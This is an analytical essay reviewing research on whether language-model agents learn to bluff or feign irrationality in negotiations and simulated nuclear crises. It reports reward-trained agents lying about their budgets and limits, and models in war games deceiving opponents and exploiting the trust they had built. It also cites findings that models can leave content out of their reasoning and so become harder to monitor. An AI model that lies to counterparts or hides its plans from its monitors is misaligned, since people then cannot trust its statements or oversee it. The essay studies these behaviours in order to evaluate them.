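For the first dozen updates, the buyer learned to open with lower offers. Its offers then became so low that sellers kept walking away, and it made its fewest deals between updates 12 and 20. It raised its opening offers for a while, then lowered them again after update 30 without losing deals. By the end, it closed 92 per cent of its purchases, and its average reward had risen from 0.01 before training to 0.77.

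The deadlock looks a little like madman play, because the buyer held out at its own expense. But holding out was unprofitable, and further training removed it. Liu and colleagues credit the buyer's later success to persuasion, though we can't tell from the scores alone whether it had become more persuasive or had learned which prices the seller would accept. However, the buyer also did well against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller it had never faced in training.

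One pair of conversations shows how training changed the way the buyer bargained. The buyer had $56 to spend on a bottle of cologne that had cost the seller $23.24. Before training, it offered $50, then truthfully said that $56 was its maximum and paid it. After training, it offered $10, then $25, then $30, and said, "I can go no higher," although it had another $26 to spend. The seller noted in its private reasoning that the buyer had capped its offer, and accepted.

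This false ultimatum may not have come from training. In the same conversation, the untrained seller also falsely said that it could not go below $30, so the model could already lie about its limits before any reward. The trained buyer's opening came from a sample message in its instructions, in which a buyer who is "tight on budget" asks to pay $10. The trained buyer asked to pay $10 and said that it was "really tight on budget".

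*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from much the same team, describes a similar claim by a trained seller. The seller dealt with three buyers in separate conversations and had too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. It was selling a pushchair accessory that was listed at $34.99 and had cost it $18.75. It told two of the buyers that it could not go below the list price. One of them wrote in its private reasoning that the seller would not go below that price, but still countered with $18.

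That seller first learned not to sell at a loss, and then to close more deals. Its share of the possible profit on each sale started to climb only after about 30 of the 72 updates, going from about 15 to 68 per cent. The buyers could not see one another's conversations, so a false claim to one could not hurt the seller's reputation with the others.

These false limits are ordinary bluffs, like the outside options that untrained models invented, because a buyer who really had only $30 would be right to refuse a price of $31. But they affect the seller in the same way as feigned irrationality, because in both cases asking for more seems to mean losing the sale. When limits are private, an agent can get this effect by claiming to have little money, which is easier to believe than irrationality. I think this is a good reason to expect reward training to produce false limits before feigned irrationality.

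### What happened to honesty

*Used Car Salesbots?* directly measures how training for profit affects honesty. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, rewarding it only for its share of the gains from trade. In each round, the buyer and seller sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. GPT-5.2, which could see both sides' true limits, rated each agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful against its own interest).

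The researchers used two versions of the training algorithm, and the reward included no term for lying. Buyers trained with either version lowered the price by about 45 per cent of the available gains, and their honesty rating fell by about 0.35. Trained sellers raised the price by 35 or 47 per cent of the gains, depending on the version, and their honesty rating fell by 0.44 or 0.72. The more aggressive sellers pushed the average price above what the item was worth to the buyer, so the untrained buyers lost money on average.

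The researchers also tested the trained agents with the messages removed. The buyer's advantage almost disappeared, which suggests that it came from what the buyer said. The seller still got higher prices when it made a sale, but it closed only 2.5 per cent of its negotiations, compared with 63 per cent with messages. Its higher prices came from hard demands, though its messages may have helped keep buyers from leaving.

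A further test was closer to the madman strategy. Trained sellers bargained with untrained buyers, and each side knew the other's limit. Lying about costs should therefore have fooled nobody, but the trained sellers raised the price by 37 or 48 per cent of the gains. The buyers gave way to the sellers' demands even though they knew the sellers would still profit at a lower price.

That does not mean they thought the seller was irrational, because a small model may drift toward whatever number the other side repeats. There is also no sign of an act in the language. In an example from a model that had trained in both roles, the messages were almost the same bland pleasantries as before training, and only the prices had become more extreme.

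### Rewards that discourage holding out

Reward training can also make an agent less stubborn. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained two sizes of Qwen3 to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself. They then trained the models for reward in negotiations against GPT-4.1.

The imitation stage taught the models to hold out for better terms. Where a deal was possible, the larger model sold to GPT-4.1 in 97 per cent of negotiations before imitation and 49 per cent after it. Imitation also roughly doubled the models' share of the gains in most of the deals they made. After reward training, the larger model sold in 99 per cent of these negotiations, but its share of the gains returned to its original level of about 40 per cent.

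The smaller model's results as a buyer suggest that holding out was a better strategy than the one it learned from reward. After imitation, it made a deal in 69.8 per cent of its negotiations and kept 40.8 per cent of the gains from those deals, or about 28 per cent overall. After reward training, it kept 20.4 per cent of the gains when it made a deal, so even with a deal every time, it would have earned less than before.

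The reward may explain this. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points came from well-formed commands and consistent behaviour, and only 1 came from the agent's share of the gains. An agent lost points for consistency if it offered the other side worse terms than that side had already rejected, or if it accepted a worse offer than one it had turned down. An angry bargainer who raises his demands after each refusal would break the first of these rules. Bergemann and colleagues also point out that an agent earned nothing for its share whether it sensibly walked away or accepted a deal at a loss, which pushed the models toward closing deals. A study with this scoring rule would be unlikely to produce an agent that feigns irrationality, even if doing so would earn more money.

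### Copies, crowds and reputations

What a bargaining agent learns depends as much on its opponent in training as on the reward. Self-play could suppress feigned irrationality, because the opponent learns the tactic too and may also learn that outbursts are bluffs and ignore them.

Agents may also learn not to believe feigned irrationality. If two copies of a profit-seeking model train together, neither ever meets a bargainer who truly prefers no deal to a bad one, so a copy that learns accurately from its experience has no reason to think an outburst might be sincere. Researchers could give it a reason by including some opponents that really are stubborn.

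Self-play may discourage pretence and still produce hard, wasteful bargaining. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, one trained model played both buyer and seller. Prices moved in the seller's favour instead of settling at an even split, and fewer negotiations succeeded. In one condition, the seller gained 15 per cent of the available surplus and the buyer lost 22 per cent, so together they were worse off.

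Most of the studies above avoided full self-play. Lewis and colleagues froze the second agent because their agents drifted away from human language when both could learn. Bergemann and colleagues used a fixed opponent partly because two learning agents can adapt to each other and settle into poor play. But an agent trained against a fixed opponent learns only what works against that opponent, and they recommend more varied opponents for future work.

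How well stubbornness works can depend on the opponent. Liu and colleagues tested buyers against a seller whose persona prompt told it to refuse almost every offer. GPT-5.4 bought from this seller in only 7 per cent of cases, so the seller can hardly have kept more than 7 per cent of the possible gains. An ordinary seller kept roughly half against the same buyer. Against the reward-trained buyer, the stubborn seller seems to have done better than the ordinary one, despite making less than half as many sales. Subtracting the buyer's average reward from the share of negotiations that ended in a deal gives a rough figure for what the seller kept, which was about 15 per cent for the ordinary seller and about 28 per cent for the stubborn one.

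Researchers can study such mixtures by treating each way of bargaining as a single move in a larger game. They play every strategy against every other, put the average scores in a table, and look for an equilibrium, which is a mix where nobody would gain by switching strategy. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version with 20,000 simulated games for each entry in the table. The strategies included reward-trained agents and some fixed rules, such as "Tough", which never agrees and always proposes a division that gives it the most points, and "Soft", which always agrees.

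A hypothetical example shows how Tough could survive. Suppose two Soft players average 5 points each, and two Tough players get nothing. When a Tough player meets a Soft one, the Tough player gets 10 and the Soft player gets 2. If a share *x* of the population is Tough, a Tough player averages 10(1 − *x*) and a Soft player averages 2*x* + 5(1 − *x*). These averages are equal when *x* is 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Everyone then averages about 2.9 points, compared with 5 if all were Soft.

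A Tough player would refuse a good final offer even with nobody watching, so it is not feigning. A feigner would hold out against Soft players, earning 10, and give in to Tough ones, earning 2. It would do better than either a Tough or a Soft player until it began to meet many other feigners.

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, used this kind of analysis to study language models dividing items that they valued differently. It assessed the models in equilibrium by regret (how much an agent could gain by switching strategy), the total value the two sides received, and whether either side would have preferred the other's share. These measures depend only on the results of the deals, so they can show whether a tough strategy survives competition, but not whether its toughness is an act.

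Reward training would also be more likely to reinforce the tactic if the seller's reputation lasted from one sale to the next. Suppose a calm seller earns $50 from every buyer, while a furious one earns $80 from buyers who give in and nothing from those who leave. If each buyer knows nothing of earlier sales, the furious seller earns more on average only when more than 62.5 per cent of buyers give in. But if two later buyers hear that the seller gave up a sale in anger, and give in because of it, the extra $30 from each more than covers the $50 lost on that sale.

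In *Used Car Salesbots?*, the agents remembered nothing from earlier negotiations, so a seller could not give up one sale to get a better deal in the next. A reward that counts only the current deal would also leave the seller with no reason to give up a sale, even if buyers could see its history. For agents to learn to build a reputation, the researcher has to score a series of negotiations together.

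### An experiment that could find a trained madman

No published study seems to have found an agent that learned through reward to feign irrationality, for example by raging, behaving erratically or saying that it would accept a loss out of spite. The studies above found feigned interest, repeated demands and false limits instead. The lack of examples is weak evidence that reward training cannot produce such behaviour, because the agents usually had easier lies available and had little or no chance to build a reputation.

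A better experiment would make the seller's costs public. Suppose a seller's agent and a buyer divide $100, and both know that each gets nothing if they fail to agree. The agent cannot invent a high cost or another customer. To make a refusal of $40 believable, it has to seem not to care about the money. Its instructions should be to maximise its earnings over a series of ten buyers, with no sample messages or advice about manner.

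Before training an agent, the researcher should check that the tactic can improve the outcome. A scripted seller would make the same demands to the same kinds of buyer, calmly in half of the negotiations and furiously in the other half. If fury earns nothing extra, an agent that stays calm after training has learned correctly. The researcher should also check that the untrained agent sometimes has outbursts, because the algorithm cannot reinforce behavior that never occurs. If the agent has none, one group of agents could first be trained to imitate some negotiations that contain them.

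The main comparison needs four groups of agents. Two would train against copies of themselves and two against a varied population. That population should include buyers that revise their beliefs about the seller, buyers that always split the difference, and buyers that never change their offer. It should also include sellers that truly refuse low offers, so that buyers have a reason to take a refusal seriously. Within each pair, only one group's buyers would see how the seller had treated earlier buyers.

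During training, all four groups should also receive some final offers that no buyer can change or hear about, so that they can learn when putting on an act is pointless. The researcher would then test copies saved throughout training on the earlier private choice between $20 and nothing, and in ordinary negotiations. The table shows how to interpret the most likely results.

| What the agent does | Likely explanation |
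|---|---|
| Has more outbursts as training goes on, but takes the $20 in private | It has learned to feign irrationality |
| Has more outbursts and also refuses the $20 | It has become stubborn, or has a habit it cannot switch off |
| Had as many outbursts before reward training | It is imitating its training text |
| Makes high demands calmly | It has learned hard bargaining |

To test the first explanation further, the researcher would replace the agent's furious messages with neutral ones and leave its offers unchanged. If the agent earns just as much, something other than the fury persuaded the buyers. The researcher should then continue training the agent with buyers who never give in, to see whether the outbursts fade. The deadlock in Liu and colleagues' study lasted for about eight updates, so the researcher should not end this test too soon.

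## The language model that played a madman in simulated nuclear crises

The best-known claim that a language model used the madman strategy comes from a war game. For *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. One of them, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, wrote in its private notes, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Payne labelled Gemini "The Madman" and compared its approach to Nixon's.

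Payne did not train the models for the game, so if Gemini was feigning irrationality, it must have got the idea from his instructions or its earlier training. The instructions explain much of the behavior, because they described one of the two leaders as unpredictable.

### How the game worked

Payne ran 21 games with Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in all, and the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

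One model led State Alpha, which had more warheads and better technology, and the other led State Beta, which had the larger army. Payne set each game in one of seven crises, such as a race for rare minerals or a scare about a surprise attack. Nine games could run up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the state that held more territory at the deadline won.

On each turn, both models went through the same steps without seeing what the other was choosing.

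1. The model assessed the crisis, its own abilities and its opponent's honesty.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It declared a move, called the signal, and chose a move, called the action. The two did not have to match.

The models chose from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne gave each option a score between −95 and 1,000 and hid the scores from the models. The side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game early. Each model could see its opponent's last five signals and actions, and major deceptions stayed on record longer.

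Payne also added accidents. When a model chose any nuclear option, even an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that choice with one up to three steps higher. The opponent saw the higher action and did not learn that it was an accident.

### Three ways of misleading an opponent

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 |
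|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched signal | 50.0% | 71.7% | 75.3% |
| Action more aggressive than signal | 24.2% | 17.8% | 9.9% |
| Action less aggressive than signal | 25.8% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Opponents' ratings of its signals as "not credible" | 21% | 8% | 9% |
| Turns citing unpredictability as a strategy | 29% | 14% | 0% |
| Games won against other models | 33% | 67% | 50% |

Gemini's actions differed from its signals far more often than the other models' did, and it did more than it had signaled about as often as it did less. This resembles Ellsberg's first kind of madman, who might do anything, more than his second, the fanatic with a fixed aim. Gemini did less than it had announced in a quarter of its turns, which is a problem for anyone who wants others to believe their threats.

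The match rates depend on a scale that places conventional options close together and nuclear ones far apart. Payne counted an action as a match if it scored within 50 points of the signal. A model that signaled artillery exchanges (60) and then launched an all-out conventional war (100) was therefore counted as matching, while near the top of the scale a difference of one step usually counted as a mismatch. The uneven spacing doesn't explain the contrast between Gemini and Claude, because their actions had similar average scores.

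Claude misled its opponents more selectively. When its action scored below 200, it matched the signal 84 per cent of the time. Claude went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of turns where its action scored between 200 and 500, and in 60 per cent of those above 500. Payne interprets this as a plan to build trust when little was at stake and exploit it later. The uneven scale makes the contrast look sharper than it was. Sorting the turns by action also exaggerates it, because an action that went beyond its signal is more likely to land in the top group. Still, Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and two of six when there was a deadline.

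Claude's method is close to the reverse of the madman strategy. A leader who feigns madness wants the enemy to expect something terrible, so that he never has to do it. Claude's opponents expected less severe actions than it took, and they rated its signals highly credible in 51 per cent of their assessments.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it avoided escalation and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of the deadline games, a crisis in which Gemini's government faced overthrow if it lost, GPT-5.2 had been restrained for 18 turns and had just failed to carry out a nuclear threat. It then announced a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes and chose that action, but an accident turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war.

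On that turn GPT-5.2 did what it said it would, although Payne writes that it "weaponized" its reputation for restraint. Gemini was surprised because it had not believed the threat. It had reasoned that all-out war would be "economic suicide for Alpha" and decided to call the bluff, relying on the usual argument that a sane opponent would not carry out a ruinous threat.

### Whether unpredictability paid

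Gemini won four of its twelve games against other models, the worst record of the three. Payne concludes that its erratic behaviour worked less well than Claude's cunning. The sample is too small to say much, since a player with an even chance in every game would win four or fewer out of twelve about one time in five. Payne also had no calmer version of Gemini to compare it with, so its losses might have had nothing to do with unpredictability.

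A better measure of a madman's success is whether opponents back down. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents reduced their aggression on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34. Gemini, the supposed madman, made only the remaining ten, even though a reputation for madness is meant to support this kind of threat.

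Nuclear attacks rarely made opponents back down either. Opponents did so after one of Gemini's nine turns of nuclear use, one of Claude's twelve and two of GPT-5.2's seven. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 did better because nobody expected it to attack, which would fit Wong's argument that anger works best coming from someone who is usually calm. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

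Under the rules of Payne's game, a frightening reputation was of little use, and a move that looked reckless was often a good one. A model gained territory by choosing the higher option whether or not its opponent was afraid, whereas a driver in the game of chicken gains only if the other one swerves. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but mutual destruction occurred only if both chose all-out war on the same turn.

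Opponents also had no reason to think that yielding would help. A model that gave ground moved closer to losing, and the other side had no way to commit to stopping. In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight concession options, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and wonders whether training has made models unable to capitulate. The lack of assurance that the other side would stop is a simpler explanation for at least some of this behavior.

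Even the threats may have arrived too late. One passage in Payne's paper describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, but in his detailed account the opponent sees them only on the next turn, alongside the action already taken. Gemini threatened to launch everything at Alpha's cities unless Alpha ceased all operations, saying "we either win together or perish together". Payne dates this threat to turn 15, the last turn of the game. If the date and the detailed account are both right, GPT-5.2 never had a chance to give in. Gemini may not have understood the delay, but a threat its opponent could not act on looks more like imitation of how such leaders talk than a working tactic.

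A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, also criticises the accident rule, because accidents could only make an action more aggressive and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both wars, the accident escalated an action by GPT-5.2, so the raw totals overstate how far that model meant to go. Accidents occurred in 46 of roughly 650 choices, or about 7 per cent, which is too few to account for Gemini's 50 per cent match rate.

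### Unpredictable by instruction

Payne modelled the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960 and gave each leader a biography. President Alpha is young, cautious and worried about looking weak. Premier Beta is a party leader of humble origins, much like Khrushchev, and the first trait listed in his profile is "unpredictable". Several lines Payne quotes as evidence of a madman strategy closely repeat this profile.

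| Premier Beta's profile | What a model playing Beta wrote |
|---|---|
| "Intuitive with bravado" | "my own 'intuitive with bravado' style" (Gemini) |
| "Prone to dramatic gestures but ultimately calculating" | "my decisions are rooted in a calculating assessment" (Gemini) |
| "Combines pragmatic peasant wisdom with ideological fervor" | "my public ideological fervor from my private pragmatic calculations" (Gemini) |
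| "Known for unpredictable behavior that keeps adversaries guessing" | "will keep them guessing about my true intentions" (Claude) |

All four lines come from the first turn of a game, before the model had done anything to earn a reputation. The last line is Claude's, though Payne prints it among his examples of Gemini's thinking. He gives the correct source in a footnote, where he also mentions that the profile described Beta's leader as unpredictable.

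Gemini's most quoted line is that beneath its "unpredictable bravado" it is serving "the pragmatic needs of State Beta". Payne's shorter account, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), changed "State Beta" to "my state", so its readers were less likely to notice that Gemini was playing a role. News coverage such as Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* then repeated the comparison with Nixon.

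The profile may also have shaped what opponents thought of Gemini. Payne gave whichever model played Alpha an intelligence report describing Beta's leader as "erratic", with low predictability and a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. On the third turn of one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that Gemini's "leadership profile suggests erratic, dramatic gestures and dangerously high risk tolerance". Payne says that such judgments "emerged organically", but this one nearly copies the report. Some of the ratings of Gemini as not credible could also have come from the report.

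Payne anticipated the objection that his historical framing had primed the models. His first reply is that each model played both Alpha and Beta in several games, and that its distinctive behaviour persisted on either side. Readers cannot check this for Gemini from the figures he published. The only results his appendix on behaviour gives by side are that Alpha won 10 of the 18 games between different models and suffered 34 of the 46 accidents. Since accidents followed only nuclear options, the second figure suggests that models chose those options more often when playing Alpha, so the role affected at least some of their behaviour.

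The missing comparison is between Gemini's two roles. If Gemini cited unpredictability and broke its word about as often when playing the cautious President Alpha as when playing Premier Beta, the profile was not the cause. If it did so mainly as Beta, it was following a persona prompt. Payne put his full results online, so another researcher could make this comparison without running a new game.

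His second reply is stronger. The models received the same profiles, yet Gemini cited unpredictability in 29 per cent of its turns, Claude in 14 per cent and GPT-5.2 almost never. Unless Gemini played Beta far more often than the others, something about Gemini itself must have mattered. The most likely explanation is that the profile supplied the persona and Gemini adopted it more readily than the other models did, just as some models follow an instruction to act angry more fully than others.

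Payne also calls Gemini a madman because it was the only model to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war, which it did by the fourth turn of the game about a surprise attack. According to the briefing both players received, whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and failure to act first meant "certain destruction". A sane leader who believed the briefing might well have launched too.

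### Madmen without the brief

Premier Beta's profile cannot explain two other passages, because the models that wrote them were playing Alpha. After an accident made one of its moves more aggressive, GPT-5.2 wrote that this "provides a 'madman' window", since Beta might now think Alpha was willing to escalate unpredictably. Gemini, playing against itself, wrote after an accident that Beta probably now believed Alpha was "more risk-prone than I actually am", and planned to use this "madman" perception to secure its gains.

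These lines are better evidence than the famous ones. Neither leader's profile contains the word "madman", so the models presumably picked up the idea from their training text. Both models also distinguished what they were willing to risk from what the opponent might believe, and planned to exploit the difference. But the simulation caused the misunderstanding by making a move they had not chosen. They considered taking advantage of it but had not put on an act themselves.

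The models' silence after accidents fits that plan. Payne prompted models that had suffered an accident to consider telling their opponent, but none ever did. They may have been trying to look dangerous, doubted that anyone would believe them, or just failed to act on the suggestion.

There is some doubt about where Gemini's line came from. Payne dates it to turn 16 of a game about minerals, but that game had a limit of 15 turns, and he says elsewhere that Gemini's game against itself lasted nine turns. Another passage says that twelve comeback victories made up 35 per cent of games, which would require about 34 games instead of 21. Some of the paper's material may therefore come from earlier runs with different rules.

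### Ruthless, or just told to win

An earlier experiment suggests that Gemini's aggression did not depend on the profile. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if they keep cooperating. Some of the other contestants followed fixed rules, such as Tit-for-Tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

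In this tournament, Google's Gemini models exploited opponents who cooperated and retaliated against those who defected. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which proved disastrous against hostile opponents. Payne sees clear parallels with the nuclear games, though the tournament used an earlier generation of models. The parallel supports the idea that Gemini models are aggressive in many settings, but it weakens the claim that they act mad, because Gemini's strategy in the tournament was self-interested and fairly easy to predict. In his summary of the nuclear games, Payne recalled the tournament and described Gemini as "ruthless, rather than unhinged".

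Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, doubt that the aggression in such games comes from the model at all. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they had AI players lead two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, through a border crisis. In the first version, the players set their own goals, and they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

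League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have settled the matter. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways: players could write any move they liked, and at first they had no assigned goal. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one crisis, varying the form of the moves and the source of the goal separately. That experiment would also help explain Gemini's behaviour. If a model takes wild risks only after someone tells it to win, the risks may reflect the weight it gives to winning rather than any pretence.

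GPT-5.2's reversal fits their hypothesis. Payne attributes it to time pressure, but his deadlines came with other changes. In the minerals game, for example, both players were told that whoever held more territory on the last turn would take everything. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the crisis.

Another experiment shows how much the ranking of models can change with the game. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest with a rival that could not retaliate, and told them that the state's leaders expected to win. In English, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in every run, even when its side was far ahead. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 79 to 93 per cent of runs, depending on the balance of power. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 had been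 the most restrained of the three models whenever there was no deadline.

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear policy and wargaming, look for the cause in the models' training text. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that the available writing on nuclear strategy has a lot about threats and resolve but much less about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and the doubts officials express in private rarely reach the training text.

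League and Dawson saw something similar in games about the Napoleonic Wars, where France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. A model could produce a madman's threat in the same way, by repeating a familiar pattern when a scene resembles the Cold War. Panda and Reddie's explanation accounts for why models know the tactic, but League and Dawson's models had learned from the same text and still kept the peace in some versions of the game. A model's goal may determine whether it uses the tactic.

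Nobody seems to have repeated Payne's tournament with newer models. Touchent's test included some models released after Payne's, but each made only one move. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents a more recent test of how leading models answer questions about nuclear policy. Neither test simulates a crisis in which two players build reputations. It is therefore unknown whether the current Gemini models would still play Premier Beta as a madman.

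### What private reasoning can prove

Haldeman knew Nixon's plan, so his diary is good evidence that Nixon was pretending. Gemini's notes look like an even better source, since they come from the player itself. On the first turn of a game, it wrote, "I know when I am performing for the cameras." If that report is true, Gemini was pretending.

But Gemini wrote this in answer to Payne's prompts, which required every model to judge, on every turn, how well it could reason about its own reasoning. Both parts of its answer were also already in the profile, which described a man who seems wild and is "ultimately calculating". A model that plays this character well will give him shrewd private thoughts as well as a dramatic public manner. We therefore cannot tell from the notes whether a calculating model was pretending to be mad, or whether the model was writing the part of a calculating man who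 pretends.

Payne takes the notes seriously because the models wrote their assessments before choosing a move, and his program gave them that text word for word when they decided. The text could therefore influence the decision, and could not be an excuse invented afterwards. He adds that Claude's stated limit, to threaten all-out nuclear war but not start it, matched what it did. Payne and Alloui-Cros had likewise concluded from nearly 32,000 written explanations that the models' reasoning was instrumental to their choices.

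A model's explanation may not affect its choice of move, even when the explanation comes first in the text. The model may already be inclined toward a move when it starts writing, and the explanation may come from the same inclination. The connection between explanation and choice can also be weak. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote in its notes that its restraint was failing, and then chose restraint again.

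Touchent's experiment gives more direct evidence that reasoning can matter, because he deliberately changed the language Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned in while keeping the question in English. In a situation where its side was already winning, the model recommended a nuclear launch in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. In Japanese it often brought up the moral consequences of an attack, which were not in the instructions.

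This shows that the way a model reasons can change its decision. The written argument may not have been the cause, since switching languages may change many other things inside the model. A model may also describe its own motives inaccurately. A note such as "I am performing" could alter its next move even if the note was false when the model wrote it.

Private notes are also becoming less reliable as proof that a model is not pretending. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, explains that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their working. They are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning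 when told to, though they struggle to do this over very long texts.

In the institute's tests of omission, models were explicitly told to leave things out, so the tests do not show that models conceal their plans on their own initiative. But a capable model might now plan a simple bluff without writing it down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the findings, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. Searching a new model's notes for the word "madman" and finding nothing would therefore be weaker evidence that the model had not planned a bluff than the same result would have been for Payne in early 2026.

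Payne's design makes a better test possible, because his program gives the model its own notes before it decides. A researcher could stop a game after Gemini has written that its unpredictability is a tool, replace that sentence with a neutral one, and let the model choose its move many times with each version. If the moves stay the same, the sentence did not influence them. If they become calmer with the neutral sentence, the idea of looking unpredictable had some influence, though the researcher would still need to repeat the test with President Alpha's profile to rule out the persona as the cause.

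The researcher could also remove the audience, as in the private choice between $20 and nothing. In half of the runs, the researcher would tell Gemini that its opponent has already fixed its remaining moves and will never see what Gemini does. In Payne's game, a model that stopped pretending to be irrational might still choose a nuclear strike, because the higher option wins territory. The test would therefore need a crisis in which the attacker loses more than it gains by escalating.

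## Nuclear threats handed to a machine: experiments on the British public and Parliament

A leader who feigns madness wants his opponents to think that he would start a nuclear war however much it harmed his own country. A computer controlling the missiles might actually do so, because it follows its program, which need not factor in that harm. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that a government could therefore make nuclear threats more believable by automating them. They tested the idea on the British public and on Members of Parliament (MPs).

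Automating a threat is a commitment tactic that a leader can use without pretending to be irrational. In the game of chicken, it is like locking the car into an autopilot that only goes straight. The other driver then has to judge whether the autopilot is on and whether anyone can still turn it off, rather than whether his opponent minds crashing.

Schwartz and Horowitz compare automation with older ways of making nuclear threats believable. A leader can let junior officers launch, keep missiles ready to fire at short notice, make a public threat that would be humiliating to drop, or seem mad. In all these cases a person still has to decide to launch, and an opponent can hope they won't. Automation weakens that hope but doesn't remove it, because people have to design the system and switch it on, and they may be able to override it.

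### The officer in the bunker

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed a partly automated system known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it went through three steps once someone had activated it.

1. Sensors watched for the radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure that a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory would cause.
2. If they detected an explosion, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
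3. If the link was dead, the system passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

On this description, the machine determined which human officer would make the decision. That officer could refuse, which made retaliation less certain but also gave some protection against a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned.

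The Soviet Union built Dead Hand to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed its leaders. That threat is fairly easy to believe even without automation, since the survivors would have little left to lose. Moscow did not announce the system during the Cold War, so it could not work as a commitment tactic. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States needs its own Dead Hand, also wanted it for retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether automation could also help a country trying to take territory.

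### Three experiments

The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, a computer would make the final decision, and Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

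The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 British citizens, and about half read each version. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier draft of the paper, reports that everyone had first read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons.

Automating the threat added 12.3 percentage points to the average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry it out. It also made people more reluctant to cross Putin's red line. The share strongly opposed to using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia was 10.9 per cent (44 people) when Putin had the final say and 20 per cent (roughly 80 people) when the computer did. Support for crossing the line changed less, and was between 42 and 47 per cent in both versions, so some of the additional people who were strongly opposed would probably have been mildly opposed or undecided without the automation.

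Schwartz and Horowitz recognised that the sentence giving a computer the final say might exaggerate the contrast, since a real system could have an override. They removed that sentence and the matching one about Putin for the second experiment, in February 2024. The roughly 1,060 citizens who took part still found the automated threat more believable. They were also more reluctant to cross the line, though this time the difference was not statistically significant. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article about the research, reports a rise in credibility of over 13 points among "over 1,000 British citizens". If that figure comes from the second experiment, the softer wording did not make the automated threat any less convincing.

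The third experiment, in October 2024, tested the softer wording on 117 MPs. Because the group was small, each MP read the vague warning and then both explicit threats in random order. The table shows their average answers.

| | Vague warning | Threat without automation | Automated threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
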